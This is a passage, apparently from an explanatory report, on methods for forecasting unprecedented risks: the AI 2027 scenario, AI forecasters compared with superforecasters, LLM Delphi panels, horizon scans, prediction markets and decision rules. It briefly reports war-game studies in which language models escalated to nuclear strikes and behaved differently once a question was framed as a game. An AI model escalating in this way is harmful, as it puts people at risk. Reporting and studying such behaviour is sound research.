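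*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older experiment with similar results, in which eight copies of a model each ran a country, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested were prone to arms races and sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Escalation fell substantially in the paper's own rerun of the game, which made simple changes to the set-up, so the original result depended partly on the instructions.

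Even the language of the prompt may affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike, as the title of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) implies. The study put nine models in charge of a country with nuclear weapons whose rival had none. It fixed the history of the crisis so that only the language of the prompt differed when the models chose their next move, a difference that should not affect a human government's willingness to launch.

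The rules of that game also rewarded a nuclear launch, which destroyed the rival and won the game at once. When the researchers asked directly about using nuclear weapons, several models refused to answer, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour when it treats the decision as real, and the same may be true of human players.

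Fewer studies compare language models directly with people. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and 214 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions, and their simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions. Green's experiments suggest that role-playing works, and if it works because players take on their characters' interests and temperament, the models' failure to do so is a serious weakness.

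### Why a detailed story seems likelier

A written scenario is like a single run of a game in which the authors play every side. Readers may find it more convincing than a bare forecast because they can see how each event leads to the next. But each added event makes the whole story less probable:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second factor is at most 1, so A and B together cannot be more likely than A alone. The tendency to judge them more likely is called the *conjunction effect*. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The typical estimates were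 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension.

The break was easier to imagine because the invasion gave a reason for it. Naming loss of control as a cause seems to have had a similar effect in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Adding details can make a scenario much less likely. If a scenario contains ten events and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A scenario can still be useful if its details are wrong, because many different stories may lead to the same kind of crisis. It is better to estimate the probability of that kind of crisis than of one particular story, and to do so before reading the story.

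### AI 2027

The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate its own research and develops superintelligence by the end of 2027. The race continues in one of its two endings and slows down in the other.

The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They added the hopeful ending later to show how things could go better.

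The stated goal of *AI 2027* was accuracy, but its team chose 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, not the year by which they gave it a 50% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept the original date, partly because changing it would have been annoying.

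Repeatedly choosing the most likely next step can also make events in a story happen too fast. Suppose a technology must pass through three stages, each with a 50% chance of taking 4 months, a 30% chance of taking 8 months and a 20% chance of taking 24. A writer who always picks the most likely duration gets a total of 12 months, but the chance of finishing that quickly is only 12.5%. The median total is 24 months, because delays can add much more time than good luck saves.

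The individual details are unlikely too. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled that the team had given the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Any other specific set of goals would also have been improbable.

Still, the concrete predictions made the scenario unusually easy to check.

| Subject | AI 2027 | Outcome |
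|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading American company's advantage over domestic rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
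| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Leading company secure against major criminal groups and insiders, mid-2026 | Yes | Apparently not |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by combining the results of its numerical predictions into a single measure of pace. At a pace of 50%, events take twice as long as in the scenario. In February 2026, the team estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event set at the end of 2027, 33 months after the scenario's publication, would take about 51 months and happen in mid-2029.

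That figure averages several categories of prediction. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the team did not want that subject to dominate. The choice of average moves the same event forward by seven months. One category can also distort the result. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team explained that the 17% score for AI's speed-up of research was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level.

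In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. They considered their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest numerical error, because the survey they had chosen to measure attention showed no increase, though they suspected that the survey was a poor measure. Todd rated the scenario among the most accurate recent forecasts of AI, but that judgement relies partly on the team's own grading.

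Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the story. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

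The estimate behind this change is very uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3-fold to threefold. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) adds that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. Tadepalli also argues that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where useful data may be much harder to collect. AI 2027 puts both developments in the same year, but so far there is direct evidence only for the faster research.

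## Can AI systems stand in for the expert panel?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as skilled humans on questions that resolve within a few months. An AI system can also answer in minutes, while a three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months. Whether AI systems could replace a panel on an unprecedented risk is far less certain, because most of the evidence comes from ordinary questions with plenty of recent news and data.

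### How an AI forecaster works

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the American rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system gave an estimate of 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system works. Several copies of a language model research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has already found, and each produces a probability. Averaging these probabilities helps because they vary a lot: one copy may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. When the researchers had another model read all the answers and choose a final figure, the result was worse than the average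 because the model gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when they told it to look for points of disagreement and run extra searches to settle them.

The last step is a statistical adjustment. Language models tend to hedge, for example by giving 60% to an event that deserves 85%. Alur and colleagues correct this with *Platt scaling*, a form of extremising:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

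Analysts choose a and b to fit questions whose answers they know. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, but a forecast of 0.3% becomes about 0.017%. A correction that is modest for everyday questions can therefore shrink a tiny risk almost twentyfold. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning systems in its tournaments also set a minimum and a maximum for their forecasts. This can cause the opposite error, because a system with a minimum of 1% would report a 0.3% risk as 1%.

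### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

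*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of large language models. By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

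The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new ones, so the comparison depends on adjusting for the questions' difficulty. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but good experimental evidence supports the point about teams. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, noted that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

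### What the market questions measure

The institute considers questions from forecasting sites and markets to be the better test of judgement, because many concern one-off events. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters on these questions. However, participants can see the market's probability as it stood ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market probabilities it was shown.

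Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who just copied that price would score 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored 75.6. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, which is still lower than if they had copied it.

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Dominus says the entries lost to the price that forecasters were shown, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and slightly harder to beat. Even so, three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by copying the older price.

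Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did beat the market when each was tested separately. Dominus thinks separate tests are fair because other people had already singled out these two. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had picked out Cassi's system because it ranked high on largely the same questions, so its result may owe more to luck.

Other evidence also suggests that AI forecasters add information of their own. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. Most unprecedented risks, however, have no well-informed market price to start from.

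### Ten professionals against 274 bots

Metaculus reduces the copying problem by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems, or "bots". *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the procedure. Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the professionals do not answer, then forms a team from the top ten. On the shared questions, the bots have 90 minutes to respond, while the ten professionals have three days and can discuss their reasoning. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is its median. If b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened, the bots' score is:

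100 × ln(b/p)

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figures. A score of −0.26 is like giving 59.8% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 60%, and a gap of that size could easily be luck (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the gap was like 49% against 60%. But the tournaments are too small to rule out a modest human lead. The plausible range for the spring result ran from −4.9 to 2.4, and professionals still took the top four places in the summer individual ranking.

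A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, equivalent to 53% against 60%. In the spring tournament, too, teams stopped improving at about ten bots and got worse as more were added. The weaker bots probably share many mistakes, which a median would not cancel out.

Live tournaments like these are more convincing than many earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that those claims relied on questions that had already resolved. The answers to such questions may be in a model's training data, or a search may return an article written after the event.

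### A Delphi panel of language models

An AI forecaster answers questions whose outcomes will eventually be known. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried something closer to the work of a risk panel, which has to estimate quantities that nobody can observe. They gave five copies of a language model different roles, such as threat analyst, compliance officer and malware reverse engineer. The panel then followed the usual Delphi steps, with another model summarising the answers and reasons between rounds.

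Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on questions with known answers. They took AI systems' published scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one system's score and had the panel predict it from the rest. When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role on the panel, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five percentage points on average. Predictions that simply used the average of the other systems' scores were off by 12 to 20 points.

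This task was easier than a real panel's. The copies answered only once, so the test did not measure whether exchanging reasons improves accuracy. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI systems were involved. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmarks, two of the three correlations became negative. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than all those shown, so the panel had to extrapolate, as people estimating an unprecedented risk nearly always must.

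They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals would be to create working malicious software with help from AI systems of varying ability. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human panel by 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8. In the second study, on ransomware, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers.

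In the third study, on melting ice sheets, the human experts' median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 120 mm to sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, while both models gave about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The simulated panels therefore agreed with people most on questions with a known starting point nearby, and least on the distant questions for which a panel is most needed.

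### Reasons for doubt about unprecedented risks

Agreement between language models and human experts is hard to interpret, because the models learn from the same papers and reports that experts write and read. The ice-sheet study was public before either model's training data ended, so that data may have included its results. A simulated panel can also reproduce experts' mistakes. A perfect imitation of the virologists who forecast the 2025 laboratory trial would have been just as wrong about how many beginners would succeed.

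Giving the copies different roles does little to make their errors independent. In the ransomware study, copies of the same model with different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. Different models in the same role differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. Agreement to within half a point among five copies is therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts reaching the same view. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between models. Even the resulting range may be too narrow, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

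AI forecasters may also share superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change. Metaculus reminds its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This advice suited the spring 2026 tournament, in which two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", but it is a poor guide to AI progress.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI has since solved two. A single miss like this could be chance, and Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI. But most human forecasts of AI progress since 2021 have also been too low.

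It is hard to know when to overrule a forecaster with a good record on other subjects. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They put it at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was too different from those the systems had forecast well, but admitted that this conclusion was convenient, since he belongs to a movement working for such a treaty.

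### Conditional and causal questions

Risk panels often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an epidemic is if governments restrict some kind of research. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers who spoke to Alexander a year later expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

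Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a government, because it does not isolate the effect of the policy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the research is dangerous and carries a 5% risk of an epidemic, and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe and carries a 0.5% risk. Restrictions would halve the risk in either case. Governments would impose them 80% of the time if the research is dangerous and 10% if it is fairly safe.

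Risk if governments restrict the research = (0.16 × 2.5% + 0.08 × 0.25%) / 0.24 = 1.75%

Risk if they do not = (0.04 × 5% + 0.72 × 0.5%) / 0.76 = 0.74%

Restrictions always halve the risk, but the risk is still more than twice as high when they are in place, because governments mostly impose them when the danger is greater. A *causal forecast* estimates the effect of the policy itself. One way to approach it is to ask about the dangerous case and the safe case separately. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

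Researchers cannot directly check a causal forecast about the real world, because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find the true odds and the decision's true effect. The game is simpler than real politics, so good forecasts of it would prove little by themselves. The comparison between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may carry over better to the real world, and Alexander thinks it would at least provide preliminary evidence.

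### What cheap repetition makes possible

Repetition can expose badly worded questions. One question in the ransomware study included a typical ransom of $550,000 and the share of victims who pay, 30%. The question was about the size of the payment, but four of the five copies in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, and reworded the question. GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median. They also reran the ice-sheet study with post-2018 observations, which lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. Human experts would have had to meet again, and might have stuck to their earlier answers.

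AI forecasters can also gather more evidence than people have time for. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters, after doubting in 2025 that they could. De Neufville argues that people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This advantage is likely to be smaller for an engineered pandemic, where the most useful records may be secret or may not exist.

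Harford objects that a forecast's value lies partly in the work of making it. A scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think through a problem, and taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An official who receives a probability from a machine misses these benefits. AI and human forecasts can also be used together. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets AI probabilities, with the reasoning behind them, beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, so readers can see where they disagree before the questions resolve.

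## How are the results used to monitor risks and make decisions?

Organisations use foresight exercises to choose which dangers to watch, notice when one is growing, and decide what to do about it. Researchers have begun to check how well horizon scans and prediction markets work for the first two purposes. There is much more disagreement about whether governments should base decisions on the probability of something that has never happened.

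### How a horizon scan works

Since 2009, William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge and colleagues have run a yearly horizon scan for wildlife conservation. They adapted the Delphi method to find little-known developments that deserve attention. A typical scan has five steps:

1. About 25 panel members consult their colleagues, and each proposes a few developments.
2. Every member privately scores the whole list from 1 to 1,000. A high score means that a development is both little known and likely to matter.
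3. The organisers keep the highest-scoring candidates, usually a few dozen, and ask members who did not propose them to research them.
4. The panel meets to discuss what the members found.
5. Members privately score the remaining candidates again, and the organisers publish the top 15.

Climate change would score badly in such a scan because it is already well known, but a specific side effect of a new climate technology might score well.

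About ten years after the first scan, Sutherland and colleagues reviewed its 15 issues. Five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensors for monitoring the environment. Six had produced moderate effects, one had produced little effect and three had not emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a good result for issues that few people were discussing in 2009, but there is no baseline to compare it with. Suppose the panel had rejected 45 other candidates and 30 of those also grew in importance. The success rate would be 73% for the chosen issues and 67% for the rejected ones, so the scoring would have added very little. Some of the reviewers had also worked on the scans.

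Similar panels have looked at biological engineering. In 2017 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues in Britain and the United States started with 70 candidate issues and chose 20, including new kinds of gene drive (a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population) and technologies for responding quickly to pandemics. In 2020 Luke Kemp and colleagues repeated the exercise with 38 people from a wider range of countries. Their 20 issues included the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain. The lists help governments decide what to investigate, but they contain no probabilities, and both are less than ten years old.

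### Prediction markets as monitors

A yearly scan is too slow to track a war or an outbreak. LEAP surveys its expert panel every month, and prices on prediction markets can change by the minute. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%.

The founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, writing in Asterisk (2026), counted 2,821 markets on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket that could help monitor risks, with $3.8 billion traded on them. Of these, 199 covered conflicts over periods of a day or a week, so their prices give a nearly live record of how traders think a conflict is developing. In June 2025, when many Middle East experts dismissed the idea of American strikes on Iran, traders put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and the bombers were in fact on their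 way.

Prediction markets are much less useful for detecting a danger that nobody is talking about, because a story has to be fairly big before it attracts enough traders. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 averaged only $8,000 in trades. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level at the end of 2021. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level.

Publicity can also distort the price. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders saw a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. The price had fallen to 5% by the time Scientific American published *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* on 1 June. An infectious-disease researcher quoted in the article called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low", and the epidemiologist Bill Hanage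 thought the bets reflected how the public felt.

Traders did better on a question with good public data. They gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record, close to the 28% estimated by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather.

Specialists can trade in a prediction market even when its subject does not attract the public. In the pilot markets described in *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks*, meteorologists and climate scientists traded with a computer program that always offered a price, so they didn't have to wait for another trader. Some connected their own models directly to the market. The pilots showed that experts can use such a market, but not that it would be accurate decades ahead. Organisers may not need a market, because in experiments reported in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, asking people for probabilities and combining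 the answers well was often at least as accurate as a market.

### A million resolved questions

In October 2026, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a study in PNAS that tested forecasts on about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects over ten years. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the paper's summary, quoted in Tabarrok (2026), *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because people got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

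The platforms were biased on some of the most consequential subjects. They overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. Good overall calibration can hide such errors. Suppose forecasters give a 20% probability to each of 500 conflict events and 500 election events, and 10% of the conflict events and 30% of the election events happen. Overall, 20% of the events happen, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated.

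The preprint *The knowability of the future*, which has a nearly identical summary, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". That may be true of the kinds of events people bet on, but the claim is much weaker for unprecedented risks. If a decade passes without a world war, every betting price above zero will look too high, whatever the true risk was.

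*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used the same formula as Platt scaling to estimate how far the prices of 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket should move to match the outcomes. If b, the multiplier in that formula, is greater than 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, b averaged 1.32 for trades more than a month before the outcome, so a price of 70 cents meant a probability of about 75%. For politics, b was 1.73. If the formula's constant, a, is zero, a political contract priced at 20 cents has only about an 8% chance of paying out, so an official who took the price literally would overstate the risk.

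Le's analysis left out prices below 5 cents, where most estimates of unprecedented risks fall. Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so its prices could not go as low as the experts' 0.3% estimate for a large human-caused epidemic. Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is slightly too high. If a one-year contract costs 1 cent and the true risk is 0.1%, betting against it ties up 99 cents for an expected profit of 0.9 cents, which is probably less than the money would earn in a savings account.

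### Should policy rest on a probability at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Estimates of extinction from AI have neither an accepted reference class nor a tested theory to rest on. Some forecasters have good records on other subjects, but nobody has a record of forecasting events like this one.

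Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that putting a percentage on an expert's intuition does not make it such a reason. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

One reply is that every decision implies a probability anyway. For example, a $50 billion measure that would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is worth the money if that chance is above 1%, because 0.5 × 1% × $10 trillion is $50 billion. A government that considers only these costs and rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if nobody has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government need not believe the risk is that low. It may think that people who want an expensive restriction have to justify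 it, and that they haven't.

Another reply is that people who state risks as numbers can see disagreements that they would miss if they used words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

Governments have good reason to ask experts for numerical estimates, but less reason to act on the average. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction after months of debate, and their accuracy on short-range forecasts did not show whom to believe. A government can collect the estimates and then choose a policy that does not depend on any one of them being right.

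### Three ways to decide

Suppose a government is deciding how to regulate a risky kind of laboratory research. A disaster would cost $1 trillion, and three groups of experts put its probability over the next decade at 0.02%, 0.2% and 2%. The government can allow the research, require safeguards that cost $3 billion and cut the risk by 70%, or impose a ban that costs $7 billion and cuts the risk by 95%. The table adds the cost of each policy to the expected cost of the remaining risk.

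| Policy | Total if the risk is 0.02% | Total if the risk is 0.2% | Total if the risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Safeguards | $3.1 billion | $3.6 billion | $9 billion |
| Ban | $7.0 billion | $7.1 billion | $8 billion |

*Expected value* uses one combined probability, so the recommended policy depends on the aggregation rule. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both about 0.2%, and at that probability the government should allow the research. The arithmetic mean is 0.74%, at which safeguards would be the cheapest option at $5.2 billion.

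The government could instead keep the range of probabilities and choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. That policy is the ban, which never costs more than $8 billion. This rule offers protection if the most worried experts are right, but it bases the decision on their estimate alone. If one more group said 10%, only that group's figure would count.

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed *robust decision making*, a method for finding a policy that does acceptably well in many futures. Suppose a policy is acceptable in a column if it costs at most $4 billion more than the cheapest policy there. Allowing the research fails this test if the risk is 2%, and the ban fails it in the other two columns. Safeguards pass in all three, although they are never the cheapest.

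In a real study, researchers use a computer to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for what the failures have in common. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for a changing climate. In the laboratory example, safeguards would stop being acceptable if the risk rose above 3.2%, or if the risk was 2% and they prevented less than 55% of it. The government therefore knows what to monitor, and can test the safeguards without first settling the argument about the probability.

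The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the standard. No policy would pass at $2 billion, while both safeguards and the ban would pass at $7 billion. The method also covers only the futures and policies that the analysts thought to include.

### Triggers for reassessment

Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely, and the 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues suggests that they also prepare for rapid AI progress. It recommends that they use AI forecasts to help construct scenarios, and that agencies agree in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans.

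Proposed triggers for action include an AI system completing weeks-long software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The right evidence depends on the decision. New capabilities should prompt a reassessment of safety measures, while changes in employment should prompt help for workers. Yearly assessments could be too slow, so the review recommends tracking several indicators continuously.

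Some of these would be hard to measure. AI companies hold most of the data on how far they have automated their own research, and they may not want to share it. The review also suggests asking researchers how much AI helps them, but it cites a trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, though they believed they had been 20% faster.

Even a good indicator of a rare danger will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a dangerous situation develops in 1% of years, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those years and 5% of the others. When the sign appears, the chance that the danger is real is:

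(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

That is high enough to justify a review, but perhaps not an expensive ban. This is a good reason to have the trigger prompt a reassessment and to reserve drastic measures for stronger evidence.

A threshold is also of little use if nobody has agreed what to do when it is reached. When AI matched top virologists on a written test, experts' estimates of the epidemic risk did not rise as earlier forecasts had implied they would.

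### Forecasts that change what they predict

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January, including unreported ones. The estimate assumed no further action and no change in behaviour. Other countries sent help, people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and the whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 29,000 reported cases. The warning may have helped prevent a much larger epidemic. But cases in Liberia began falling before much of the foreign help arrived, so the model may also have been too pessimistic.

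A forecast can also make the event it predicts more likely. Sarma and colleagues note that models of AI progress increasingly influence investment in AI. If a forecast of rapid progress persuades investors to pay for more computing power, the forecast may help cause that progress.

A forecaster can allow for such effects by looking for a forecast that stays correct after people respond to it, but there may be no such forecast if people act only when it passes a fixed threshold. Suppose an outbreak has a 40% chance of spreading if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the outbreak spreads, and the government promises to act whenever the price passes 20 cents. Any price above 20 cents is then too high, because the government acts and the probability falls to 5%, while any other price is too low, because the government does nothing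 and the probability stays at 40%. The government could avoid the problem by asking traders how likely the outbreak is to spread if the government does nothing, or by basing its response on something that traders' expectations don't affect, such as hospital admissions.

Betting markets on wars may also reveal military plans. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, report a large spike in bets on the Iran war an hour before the American strikes began. If the traders had inside information, their bets made the price more accurate but could also have warned the target. An official watching the price could not easily tell whether they had, because a trader may be acting on secret information or on a mood on social media, as the Lowy Institute points out.

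Bettors may also try to influence the event or the evidence that decides the bet. The newsletter essay *Polymarket is Making Wars More Dangerous* gives the example of a minor missile strike in Israel that the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported in March 2026, when more than $14 million was at stake on Polymarket. That much money gives some traders a strong motive to pressure a reporter.

### Do decision-makers use forecasts?

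Patchy evidence suggests that accurate forecasts often have little effect. Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have tried internal prediction markets, but only on a small scale. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted Kalshi's COVID-19 markets. In the Asterisk article, a former Metaculus employee says that the site has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. The writer founded FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and so has a commercial reason to find markets disappointing, but has also built and promoted markets and so has no obvious reason to play down Metaculus's influence.

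Horizon scans may do somewhat better. The ten-year conservation review asked 12 conservation organisations about the original issues and found that the organisations had become more aware of most of these issues and more involved in them. Some of that would have happened without the scan, because issues such as microplastics were in the news.

Governments use formal risk assessments, which can lead them to focus on the wrong version of a threat. Britain's national risk register had long listed pandemic influenza among the country's most serious risks, and officials planned mainly for influenza. The 2017 edition assumed that an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people, but COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the country.

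Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because most forecasts don't show what difference a decision would make. An official who learns that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a new law would reduce it to 19% or to 2%. They recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies, and that senior officials regularly use such forecasts in planning. Metaculus has tried these conditional questions, but according to Asterisk, institutions have not adopted those either.
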